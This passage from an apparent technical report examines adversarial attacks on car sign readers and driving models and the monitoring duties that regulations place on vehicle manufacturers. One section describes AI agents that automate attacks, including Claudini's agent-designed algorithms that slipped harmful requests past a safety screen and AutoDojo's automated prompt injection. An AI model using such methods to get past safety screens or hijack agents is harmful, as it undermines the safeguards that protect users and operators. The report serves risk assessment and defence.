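Of the combinations tested, 6.67% worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with by far the best laboratory score failed on every car, although its paper had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Two successes are too few to show that laboratory scores are misleading in a consistent direction, but the scores clearly did not predict the results on the road.

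The two successes matter as much as the 28 failures. Both were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The 2018 stickers fooled that car far more easily than they had fooled the research models in the original paper. If its manufacturer had relied on the industry average, it would have rated the attack as much harder than it was. The researchers reported the problem to the company.

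Six years passed between RP2's publication and its demonstrated success on a production car, and five years for SIB. These intervals are measured between papers, and an attacker might have succeeded sooner, since the cars were recent models and the sources describe no earlier attempt on them. For FTE, a single paper covered both the laboratory work and the attack on a commercial car. The observed intervals therefore range from zero to six years, with too few cases to give a typical value.

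The availability of public code has been just as uneven. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues released their attack code along with their papers. None of the three sign attacks had public code when the NDSS researchers wanted to test them in 2024, six, five and two years after publication. The researchers had to rebuild all three from the papers, with advice from the original authors. Two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals, and the third had a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the original. So specialists can reproduce a published attack without its code. No one seems to have measured how many weeks such a rebuild takes, although a team needs this number to estimate elapsed time for a follower.

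### Why the attacks failed on production cars

The study's main explanation is the memory for signs mentioned earlier. To test it, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but the systems in these three cars kept the sign in memory until the car had passed its position, however long that took.

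Such a memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The car would miss the sign only if the sticker worked all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. The memory also makes it easier to fake a sign. A fake with only a 10% chance of fooling the camera each time would have about a 65% chance of getting into the car's memory.

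The study develops measures of success that account for this effect and applies them to earlier attacks. The success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Most earlier work divided the approach to the sign into segments and counted an attack as effective if it succeeded in most of them, but success in most segments is not enough against a system that needs to detect the sign only once.

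But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attack combinations tried on it, and the car that both attacks fooled did remember them. Many of the attacks may have failed simply because they did not transfer to the models in these cars. Commercial sign readers are closed systems, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two causes apart. A manufacturer can, by checking what its own model reports at each moment as the car approaches the sign. If the model resists the sticker, the attacker's difficulty is adapting the attack to that model. If the model is fooled and only the memory stops the attack from working, the protection depends on a design choice that a later software update could change.

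The test conditions also limit the results. The researchers worked on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. A slow approach gives the camera many chances to see the sign, which makes a hiding attack harder, so the same stickers might work better at normal road speed. But bright light also makes a sticker easier to see properly, which may have helped the attack. The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate counts every such car from five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them.

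The researchers also tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The sticker in the running example instead makes the camera read a wrong speed limit, and neither calculation above fits that exactly. The cars in the study displayed a new limit only after passing the sign, so whether a few wrong readings on the approach matter would depend on which reading the system keeps. The manufacturer of a sign reader would have to find that out for its own product.

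### Newer driving models

Research has since moved beyond sign recognition to end-to-end planners, which use a single trained system to turn camera images into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* tested a digital attack on such planners and also a patch, with a single pattern meant to work in many scenes. On one planner, DiffusionDrive, the patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision (too few seconds before the car would hit something) from 4.9% to 22.8%. This is a serious effect on recorded driving data, but it does not show what would happen on a road, where the car's first wrong move changes all the later camera images.

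Simulators can reproduce that feedback. *AD²* (2026) attacked driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator, with camera interference of the kind that sound or electromagnetic waves could cause. Disturbing only some of the video frames degraded the driving significantly. According to the paper, research on attacks against autonomous driving still rarely uses tests in which the system's decisions affect what happens next. The paper also presents a detector for the interference, but evaluates it only against attackers who do not know about it. Many earlier defences tested only in this way failed against attackers who did know about them. The paper argues that an adaptive attack would be difficult because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns.

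Vision-language driving models, which combine images with a language model that can explain its decisions, are newer still. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compared several open-source models, using patches made without the models' internal details. It described their robustness to physical attacks as still unclear. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined whether a patch made for one such design works on another. A manufacturer would most want to know this, since an outside attacker would have to start from a public model.

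Attack research reaches new designs soon after they appear, and in some cases before they are common in cars. A team that chooses a new design cannot assume it is safe because attacks failed on older sign readers, since those failures may have depended on features the new system lacks, such as sign memory. The 2026 results come from recorded data, simulation and research models, so the time from laboratory to production car cannot yet be measured for any of them.

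### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one needed careful tuning to a given defence. Attacking each defence therefore required some of a specialist's attention, which affects both the elapsed-time and expertise ratings. A small sign of change came in 2024, when Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model, a published checklist and an image from the SABRE paper. GPT-4 correctly identified two results that no sound test could have produced.

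*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can carry out a complete attack on a defended model. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images so that the defended model gets them wrong. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls to less than half its normal level. Of the 75 defences in the benchmark, 51 come from real research code and 24 from a course that presents defences cleanly and simply. The first results appeared in March 2025, and a conference version with newer models followed in July.

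| Results published | Agent | Real research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| July 2025 | Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The best single model improved by 9 percentage points in four months, which corresponds to breaking four or five more of the 51 defences. In the March tests, attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. But these agents used a procedure that the researchers had designed for the task, and general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The models might also have seen published breaks of some defences in training, although adding the attack paper to a model's instructions did not significantly improve its results.

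The March 2025 scores are very likely too low for current models, because much of the difficulty was ordinary software work on messy code, and AI agents were already improving quickly at that. The strongest agent could not get 20 of the 51 defences to run in the form it needed, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of one software library. Carlini, Rando and colleagues point out that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing reported problems in existing software, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. A year after the first results, *Claudini* (2026) still quoted the March figures as the current results on this benchmark.

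*Claudini* used AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, to design new attack algorithms for language models. Each agent started with more than 30 published methods, wrote a new one, tested it and used the result to write the next, for around a hundred rounds with little or no human help. The best new algorithm got 80% of a set of harmful requests past a model that screens requests for safety, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second run reached 75% with a different algorithm, which suggests that the first result was not luck.

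In another experiment, the agents developed their algorithms on three small models, and the researchers then used them against a much larger model trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The algorithm carried over to the new model, but the attacker still needed full access to that model to compute an attack. Similarly, a better algorithm for computing patches to put on signs would help anyone who has obtained a car's model, but it would not provide the model.

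The agents mostly recombined published ideas and rarely produced new ones. Their success depended heavily on the library. In a test where lower scores were better, an agent with the full library reached 0.12, while one that started with a single method and an internet connection reached only 2.12. This matters for the follower in a feasibility rating, because a person can repeat any attack published with code, and an agent can now also use it to build a stronger one. *Claudini* was itself published with all its algorithms and test code.

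Attacks also appear to have improved on a different problem, prompt injection, though not against every defence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates this. Given the same number of attempts as four earlier attacks, it succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, compared with 23.1% for the best of the four. Against a defence called DataFilter, the rates were 33.4% and 5.7%. The advantage was much smaller against stronger defences, such as 7.7% compared with 5.1% for one called Progent, and AutoDojo did not beat the earlier attacks on two of the defences.

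*APEX* (2026) then tried AutoDojo on a combination of task and model considered for its own evaluation. AutoDojo improved little on the original attacks, so the paper left that setting out of its reported stress tests, and it warned that the finding applied only to that combination. The omission is reasonable and the paper discloses it. But if others drop unsuccessful attacks without saying so, published results will make automated attacks look more reliable than they are.

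None of these tests required anyone to print a patch or drive past a sign. For an attack on a sign reader, agents could plausibly shorten the software work, such as rebuilding an attack from its paper when the code is unpublished, or computing many patches for a camera unit the attacker has bought. An agent can check both steps automatically. Someone still has to put the patch on a sign and test how the car responds in different light and at different speeds. No agent benchmark described here measures how much of the total effort this physical work takes.

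An attacker who knows the field can also divide a long project into shorter tasks and hand many of them to an agent. No published experiment seems to have measured how much time this saves in an attack on a vehicle.

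## What must a manufacturer do after the vehicle is sold?

UN Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to keep up with new attack research for as long as cars of a given type are in use. ISO/SAE 21434 describes a process for doing so. Neither document specifies how often a team must review a feasibility rating or how the team should change it.

### The duties in UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), whose consolidated EU text is in the Official Journal of the European Union, works mainly through the cybersecurity management system (CSMS), a company's processes for managing cyber risks. An approval authority assesses the CSMS and issues a certificate, which the manufacturer normally needs before it can get a new vehicle type approved. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied in the EU to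 new types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, with later dates for small series. A model that went out of production before then may never have needed this approval, in which case the duties below do not cover it.

The CSMS must cover development, production and post-production. That last phase begins when the manufacturer stops making the vehicle type and ends when no vehicle of that type is still operational. If a manufacturer builds a car from 2027 to 2034 and the last one stays on the road for twenty years, the phase ends in 2054.

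These are the paragraphs that matter most after a sale:

| Paragraph | Duty of the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| 7.2.2.2(f) | Have processes that keep the risk assessment current |
| 7.2.2.2(g) | Have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to assess whether existing measures still work against new ones |
| 7.2.2.2(h) | Have processes that provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks |
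| 7.2.2.3 | Mitigate threats and vulnerabilities that require a response "within a reasonable timeframe" |
| 7.2.2.4 | Monitor continually, include cars already on the road, and be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs |
| 7.4.1 | Report the results of monitoring at least once a year, and confirm that the mitigations are still effective |

The duty that most directly concerns feasibility ratings is to keep the risk assessment current. The regulation defines risk assessment to include determining the level of risk, which in a TARA depends partly on feasibility. If a published method has cut the work on the sticker attack from six months to three weeks, an assessment that still rates the attack's feasibility as low is not current. But the manufacturer has to show the authority only that it has a process for keeping the assessment current, not that each rating is correct.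 No paragraph of the regulation requires a new rating after a particular kind of publication.

The duty to mitigate also depends on the ratings. The manufacturer must mitigate only threats and vulnerabilities that require a response, which it identifies through its own process for categorising risks. An outdated low rating can therefore leave an attack outside the duty. The regulation does not define a reasonable timeframe for mitigation either. Grimm points out that developing a software update may take months, so an update alone often could not meet a timeframe measured in days.

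Vehicle logs may not help much in detecting the sticker attack. A forged message on the car's internal network can look abnormal to a detector, but a fooled sign reader sends an ordinary message with the wrong speed limit. The manufacturer might notice if many cars reported a limit that differed from the map. Otherwise, it is more likely to learn of the attack from published research than from its own fleet.

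The annual report has a gap for risks the manufacturer has chosen to retain. The manufacturer must confirm that the mitigations it has implemented still work. If it rated an attack as very hard and therefore implemented no mitigation, it has nothing to confirm. Only the general duty to keep the risk assessment current would prompt it to review that rating.

### How authorities check

A CSMS certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority may check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer does not. It may also withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's annual report or response is inadequate. Expiry or withdrawal counts as a modification of the type approvals that depended on the certificate, and can lead to the withdrawal of those approvals.

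Authorities publish their own methods for these checks. Italy's method, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), adds surveillance audits at least every twelve months. Auditors score each checklist item 0, 1 or 2. A single 0 or an average below 1.4 means failure. Otherwise, an average of at least 1.7 is a pass, and anything lower leads to corrective action and another audit. The on-site part of a full audit takes at most five days. In that time auditors can confirm that a process for reviewing ratings exists and look at some of its results, but they could hardly redo the ratings for a whole car.

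The manufacturer may currently hold its certificate from one authority and a type approval from another. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring one authority to issue both, partly to clarify who should receive the reports. A few weeks earlier, the UK had warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities, in a comment listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

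The record-keeping requirement ends before the manufacturer's other duties do. The manufacturer must keep material made available for inspection at type approval for at least ten years after production ends. For the car built until 2034, that minimum period ends in 2044, ten years before the last one leaves the road. A team that had discarded the original TARA could still assess a new attack, but it could not find out which assumptions the old rating was based on.

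### From a research paper to a decision

ISO/SAE 21434 is not itself a law, but VCA describes the regulation's requirements as closely mappable to it. Clause 8 of the standard covers monitoring and the handling of vulnerabilities. It applies to the company as a whole and not to one project, because a newly discovered weakness can also affect products that are still in development. Grimm sets out the steps, which continue into clause 13:

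| Step | What goes in | What the team decides | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Monitoring | Information from chosen sources | Whether the information matches a trigger and deserves evaluation | Sources, triggers and cybersecurity events |
| 8.4 Event evaluation | Events | Whether an event reveals a weakness in a product | Weaknesses |
| 8.5 Vulnerability analysis | Product description or specification and, optionally, weaknesses already found | Whether an attacker can exploit the weakness in an attack path | Vulnerability analysis |
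| 8.6 Vulnerability management | Vulnerability analysis | Which countermeasures to take, or whether to accept the risk | Managed vulnerabilities |
| 13.3 Incident response | Optionally, the vulnerability analysis | How to carry out the remedy and when to close the case | Incident response plan |

Suppose the manufacturer's monitoring team follows a security conference and searches its papers for "traffic sign recognition". The search finds a new paper on stickers. Until someone determines whether the paper is relevant, the standard classes it as cybersecurity information. Someone then reads the abstract, sees that the attack works on the same general kind of sign reader as the manufacturer's, and records an event.

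The team next evaluates whether the paper points to a weakness in its own product. If it does, the team analyses whether an attacker could use that weakness against the car. This takes some engineering work because the answer depends on what the rest of the software does with a misread sign. If the weakness is a vulnerability, the team carries out a risk assessment, during which it would rate the feasibility again. It then chooses countermeasures in proportion to the risk, or accepts the risk that remains. Grimm notes that the manufacturer does not have to respond to every changed risk.

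The incident response plan names the remedial actions and the people responsible for them. It also covers whom to inform inside and outside the company, how to record new information, how to measure progress, and the conditions for closing the case. Because the standard makes incident response part of vulnerability management, a company can draw up the plan before anyone has attacked a car. Clause 13 also requires the company to follow the standard when it develops an update for cars already in use, but this doesn't determine whether the update needs a new approval.

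Clause 14 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers the end of cybersecurity support and the decommissioning of a product. The activities in clause 8 continue until support ends, which can happen while thousands of cars are still on the road. The post-production phase in UN Regulation No. 155 lasts until the last car is off the road, so the standard's support period does not fully cover it, as the German car industry association VDA points out in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025). A manufacturer that stops monitoring when support ends may comply with the standard and still breach the regulation.

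### Is susceptibility to adversarial examples a vulnerability?

Neural networks that recognize road signs are generally susceptible to adversarial examples, and engineers knew this long before today's cars went on sale. A manufacturer might therefore regard the susceptibility as a known property of the technology rather than a defect in its product.

ISO/SAE 21434's definition of a weakness covers characteristics as well as defects. A sign reader's general susceptibility to attack is therefore a weakness, even if it is well known and every competing product shares it.

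The weakness is also a vulnerability only if an attack path can use it, so the same kind of network can be vulnerable in one car and not in another. In the road tests described earlier, the 2018 stickers hid a stop sign from one production car but not from another. In the first car, the weakness was a vulnerability if missing a stop sign leads to a damage scenario in the manufacturer's TARA. The stickers' failure on the second car is evidence against only that attack path, and a different sticker might work.

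The standard's definition of a vulnerability sets no limit on how difficult exploitation can be. In practice, a team will be tempted to add one and conclude that an attack needing six months of expert work is not a realistic path. That conclusion is itself a feasibility judgement. If the team takes it from the old TARA, it is using the old rating to decide whether new research justifies a new one.

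UN Regulation No. 155 defines a vulnerability somewhat more broadly, as a weakness "of an asset or mitigation" that one or more threats can exploit. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. The definition of a vulnerability does not mention an attack path. It also covers weaknesses in mitigations, so a defence against stickers that an adaptive attack can defeat may itself be a vulnerability. The classification matters less under the regulation because the manufacturer must monitor threats as well as vulnerabilities. A new method for making stickers can be a threat that the manufacturer has to consider even before anyone knows whether it works on a particular car.

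It is unclear whether the regulation covers attacks that use stickers on road signs. The safer reading is that it does, because the camera and its software are electronic components and someone is deliberately causing them to fail. One objection is that the attacker never touches the car's electronics, and the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which fits a hacked control unit better than a sticker. But the regulation's list of threats in Annex 5 includes interference with sensors, and manufacturers must also consider relevant threats that are not on the list.

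Neural networks can be fooled in principle, and a manufacturer has to include this weakness in its risk assessment and watch for changes. It does not have to fix its cars for that reason alone. Once there is a workable attack path against its own car, it has to manage the vulnerability, which can mean reducing the risk or accepting it for stated reasons.

The rating of a well-known weakness can also go out of date. Under clause 8.4, the team checks whether an event reveals a weakness. A paper that cuts the effort of an old kind of attack to a tenth reveals no new weakness, so a team that follows the steps literally could close the event there and leave the rating unchanged. The standard does not require this outcome. Grimm notes that a previously identified weakness is only an optional input to vulnerability analysis, so a team may begin the analysis without one. But the company has to provide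 for this in its own procedures, for example by treating a drop in the effort an attack needs as a reason to go on to clause 8.5.

### What the texts leave open

The regulation sets no interval for reviewing ratings. Monitoring must be "continual" and the risk assessment "current", but a company could review its ratings just once a year, shortly before the annual report is due. If an attacker broke a defence two months after the review, the defence would keep its points in the TARA for another ten months. Several of the defences discussed earlier failed that quickly.

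Neither text provides a method for updating a TARA. In a gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) proposed a separate process for managing TARAs across a vehicle's life and its supply chain, as well as changes to vulnerability and incident handling. Grimm's thesis also identifies several gaps in how the standard deals with vehicles in operation, particularly in incident handling, and treats TARA management as a separate, continuous activity. The standard does require companies to keep information about product configurations until cybersecurity support ends. This helps a team identify the cars a new attack might affect, but not decide which of the five feasibility factors to change.

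Neither text names machine learning research as a source to monitor. The notes to clause 8 do mention researchers in general, according to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026), an analysis of how vulnerability information passes between companies under different laws. The standard therefore allows a company to monitor machine learning conferences, but it also allows a company to monitor only databases of software flaws, where a general method for fooling neural networks may never appear.

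Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under the regulation, and it must show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers. But if a supplier developed the sign reader, that supplier may be the only company that can test the model against a new attack. Medam finds that the standard defines only one way for the two companies to exchange vulnerability information, the cybersecurity interface agreement, which is a contract that divides the security work between them. According to VDA, neither the regulation nor the standard sets minimum requirements for what these agreements cover after production ends. If the contract does not require the supplier to test new attacks, the manufacturer may be unable to get the evidence it needs for a new rating.

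Medam also reconstructed seven past cases involving third-party products, such as chargers and devices that owners add to their cars, from public sources rather than from observations inside the companies. The cases suggest that information about a flaw tends to stop inside the vehicle manufacturer because the product is missing from its inventory, no trigger matches the information, or the company does not assess whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Each of these failures could also happen with a research paper about a camera model.

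### What other rules add for machine learning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) explicitly covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. It requires high-risk AI systems to include measures against them where appropriate. But Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the act, including this requirement. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further rules under those vehicle laws. Until it does, manufacturers have no direct duty under the act to make a car's sign reader robust.

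Cars are also outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products but, as Medam explains, excludes those to which the EU's vehicle safety regulation applies. It is less clear whether the act covers add-on devices such as dashcams, because the law does not settle whether they count as vehicle components. Since 11 September 2026, the maker of a covered product has had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A published sticker attack would not start the 24-hour period by itself, because "actively exploited" requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability.

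Medium-sized and larger vehicle manufacturers have similar deadlines under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of organisations. Those deadlines apply to incidents, so they would not require a company to revise a rating because of a paper either.

*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024), a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by inadequate outputs from AI components. It includes measures for vehicles in operation, which a manufacturer could use to collect evidence about how its sign reader behaves on real roads. It does not replace the feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434, which concerns how hard it is for someone to cause a bad output deliberately.

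China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It requires a cybersecurity management system much like the one in UN Regulation No. 155, and adds technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data. The standard covers the security of the vehicle's electronics and data, but does not include a specific test of whether a perception model resists adversarial examples.

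The UN's work on AI in vehicles is still at an early stage. An informal working group met four times between January and April 2026 and produced a first consolidated draft, according to a status report listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The draft describes what AI is, how the car industry uses it, its benefits and risks, and emerging practices for managing those risks, but it is not a draft regulation.

### When the manufacturer stops supporting the car

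VDA argues that manufacturers cannot in practice provide cybersecurity support until the last car is off the road. They have to choose a car's hardware before they know what attacks it will face, and may be unable to add new protection after production ends. Their software suppliers usually offer support only for a limited time. Keeping old development tools running also ties up scarce specialists. VDA wants the regulation to include an end-of-support date, which each manufacturer would set for a vehicle type or for individual parts of it. It made this demand in *Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155* (2025), and renewed the entry for it in the German parliament's lobbying register in June 2026.

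Under the proposal, active support could include following security news, analysing vulnerabilities and assessing their risk. After the end-of-support date, the manufacturer would only have to observe passively, as part of its general duty to watch for problems in products it has sold. In effect, it would stop updating the feasibility ratings on that date, while the cars were still on the road.

The association's reasons apply more strongly to updates than to ratings. Fixing an old sign reader may require development tools and hardware capacity that no longer exist, whereas revising a score after reading a paper does not. But the revised score's reliability depends on the evidence for it, and testing the attack would still require a working camera unit and enough knowledge of the old model. The association warns that companies in the supply chain may no longer have that expertise.

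The German motorists' club ADAC is lobbying against a time limit on manufacturers' obligation to provide security updates. Its entry in the same register, *Verhinderung einer Absenkung bzw. Befristung von Cybersecurity-Vorgaben an die Hersteller* (2026), reports that UN bodies are discussing a shorter obligation. The UN's interpretation document for the regulation, which VDA quotes, already allows a management system to include procedures for ending support for a vehicle type, and these may include disconnecting functions that are not mandatory. The document sets no date for ending support, and the definition of the post-production phase has not changed.

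In a paper dated 21 May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party responsible for automated and connected vehicles for guidance on the more basic matter of the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on which authority those provisions address. The paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises under the title *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*, gives the post-production phase in UN Regulation No. 155 as an example. Germany also asked about the safety of vehicles whose manufacturer ceases operations and can no longer meet its obligations.

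The regulation's main sanction is the loss of permission to sell. A manufacturer that has stopped making one model but still sells others could lose its certificate, so it has a reason to keep reviewing the old model's ratings. A company that has closed has no such reason and no staff to do the work, and the regulation does not assign its monitoring duties to anyone else.

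## Which events should cause a rating to be redone?

A manufacturer has to watch for new attacks, but it chooses where to look and what to look for. ISO defines triage as analysis to determine whether a piece of information is relevant to a product, and a trigger as a criterion for triage. If no trigger matches a new paper on sticker attacks, the team never sees the paper and doesn't redo the rating.

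Companies have mostly designed this kind of monitoring for ordinary software flaws, which have a product name and an identifying number, but attacks on machine learning models usually have neither.

### What a database search finds

The usual starting point is the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws, each with a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. An entry normally names the affected product, so a manufacturer can compare it with a list of the software in its cars.

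Basu and Staron (2025) describe such a search in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*. They began by searching the records from 2018 to September 2024 for 172 automotive keywords, but some keywords matched many unrelated records. "Audi" matched "audio", and "vehicle" matched a flaw in which attackers could use a web application as the vehicle for an attack. After refining the search and reading the results by hand, they had 1,663 automotive vulnerabilities.

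They sorted these into eight categories by the part of the system affected, none of which is for machine learning. The closest is sensors, with 19 entries in almost seven years, or about 1% of the total. An attack on a camera model might also be listed under electronic control units, which have 59 entries. Even if every entry in both categories were such an attack, which is very unlikely, they would make up less than 5% of the total.

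A newer study by the same two researchers and three colleagues appeared in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*). It covers 413 vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications account for 36.2% of them, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which sends data about the car to outside services, for 14.8% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). No share is reported for machine learning. The nearest thing to one is a warning, repeated in Evertiq's *Forskare varnar* (2026), that someone could manipulate a car's AI assistant into revealing sensitive information, which concerns language models rather than cameras.

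The count also depends a good deal on the search. The yearly figures in Basu and Staron's earlier study for the same period and database add up to 530, not 413.

Scanning the car's own code has a similar limitation. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports scans of three open-source driving systems for flaws in the software libraries they use. The scans found 91 libraries in Apollo that needed further review, one in openpilot and none in Autoware Core. A clean result is reassuring about the libraries, but the scans do not test whether an adversarial patch can fool the driving model.

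Attacks on models are missing from the database largely because a CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product. A research paper more often presents a method that works against a class of models, and its authors may not know which cars contain one. An attack on an AI system can still get a number if a company accepts that its own product has a flaw, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it assigned one to a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant. The Gothenburg data end in September 2024, so they cannot show whether car manufacturers have started assigning numbers to such attacks, and nobody seems to have published a count for 2025 or 2026.

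The missing CVE number also causes trouble when teams decide which vulnerabilities to handle first. *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry* (2026) applies common prioritisation methods to recent attacks on vehicles. These methods include exploit prediction scores, which estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw with a given CVE number. A sticker attack without a number gets no score, so a team that sorts its work by score may never reach it.

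### What manufacturers say they monitor

Grimm reproduces industry surveys from 2023 and 2024 that asked companies what sources they use for cybersecurity monitoring. In 2023, the most important source worldwide was the companies' own development documents, but in the US and Japan it was closed communities where companies share information about threats. By 2024, external sources had moved ahead, especially vulnerability databases and suppliers. Use of data from the vehicles themselves was growing slowly. Respondents could name several sources, but no source reached 70% in either year.

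The change between the two years may be smaller than it looks. Grimm notes that the 2024 results separate development documents from code scans and include quality reports from the field, so the internal sources are spread over several bars. The surveys also record only whether a company uses a source, not what it searches for there. A company that reads machine learning papers would probably have ticked "open sources", as would one that only reads the news.

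Companies that rated themselves as very mature in 2023 used vehicle data twice as often as others, and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, three times as often. They also used researchers and hacker forums more. These are better places to hear about a sticker attack than a vulnerability database. But the companies graded their own maturity, and the survey does not show that they found problems sooner.

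### Where attacks on models appear first

Researchers usually post machine learning papers on preprint servers before a conference accepts them. The first AutoAdvExBench results, for instance, appeared four months before the conference version, so a team that follows only conference programmes would have learned of them late. But preprints also contain more mistakes. The first reported break of the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere came from a test with a bug, as described earlier, so a preprint should prompt a team to review a rating but not yet to change it.

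Security conferences are slower, but their papers are more likely to involve real products, as with the road tests of sign attacks on four production cars. Some demonstrations never become papers. In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee described on its blog how a strip of black tape made the camera of a 2016 Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. A team with its own sign reader would have wanted to know about this, but might have missed it by checking only CVE entries and conference programmes.

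MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. The Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), an industry group, publishes a similar matrix of attacks on vehicles. Both are good for checking that a TARA has not left out a whole type of attack, and for choosing search terms. They are less useful for early warning, because someone has to notice an attack before adding it. Auto-ISAC's members also share information privately, which can include unpublished attacks.

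Public databases of AI incidents collect reports after harm has occurred. Most of these reports concern accidents and misuse, so a team would have to pick out the few in which someone deliberately deceived a vehicle. A bug bounty can bring in reports before any harm occurs, but only if its rules cover attacks that alter the camera's surroundings. If the rules cover only software, a report of a sticker that fools the camera will be rejected, and the person who sent it may post the attack online instead.

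Fleet data could reveal an unreported attack. Grimm argues that vehicle monitoring should record the physical situation as well as network traffic, because attacks can have physical causes, such as a manipulated sensor or environment. An attack on many cars may also have similar effects at about the same time. If dozens of cars misread the same sign in the same week, someone may have altered it, whereas misreadings scattered across the country are more likely to come from a fault in the model.

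Drivers also notice when their cars misbehave. Grimm describes how reports from dealers, customer helplines, the press and authorities can pass through several levels of support before they reach a manufacturer's security team. A driver who complains that the car displayed a speed limit of 85 in a 35 zone will probably sound like someone with a faulty camera. Unless the support staff have a reason to ask about the sign, the complaint may never reach the security team.

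### Eight triggers

The table lists events that can make the rating of a machine learning component wrong. Two of the examples are invented.

| Trigger | Example | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| New attack on the same kind of model | The patch in *Off the Rails*, for teams that use end-to-end planners | Elapsed time |
| Attack shown without inside access | ud din and Ahmed's attack on lane keeping | Knowledge of the item |
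| Attack code released | The algorithms published with *Claudini* | Expertise and elapsed time |
| Demonstration on a production vehicle | McAfee's tape on a speed limit sign | Elapsed time, through better evidence on adapting the attack |
| Break of a defence the rating relies on | Carlini's one-line change that defeated SABRE | Elapsed time credited to the defence |
| Base model made public | A supplier's confidential vision model appears online (invented) | Knowledge of the item and elapsed time |
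| Change to the model, sensor or area of use | An update removes the sign reader's memory (invented) | Any factor, and possibly the impact |
| Incident in the field | Protesters stop driverless taxis with traffic cones | All five factors, through evidence of what the attack really took |

Not every trigger matters to every rating, because a factor already at zero points cannot fall. The invented sticker attack has zero points for knowledge of the item, so a report of someone fooling a similar sign reader without inside knowledge would matter only if it also changed the estimate of time or skill. A team can work out in advance which triggers could change the rating of each attack path and give those the most attention.

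Code is often released long after the paper, if at all. The three sign attacks in the road tests still had no released code years later. If a team decides that repeating a paper's attack would take an expert several months, it can reasonably close the case at the time. It should still keep the paper on a watch list, because a later code release can invalidate that decision without any new research.

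A demonstration on a production car is usually stronger evidence than a laboratory result, because it reflects the difficulty of adapting the attack to a commercial system. It can be relevant even if the car is a competitor's, because several manufacturers may buy their cameras from the same supplier. A re-rating trigger that names only the company's own brands is therefore too narrow. The Gothenburg researchers similarly note that several makes of car can share a chip and its flaws.

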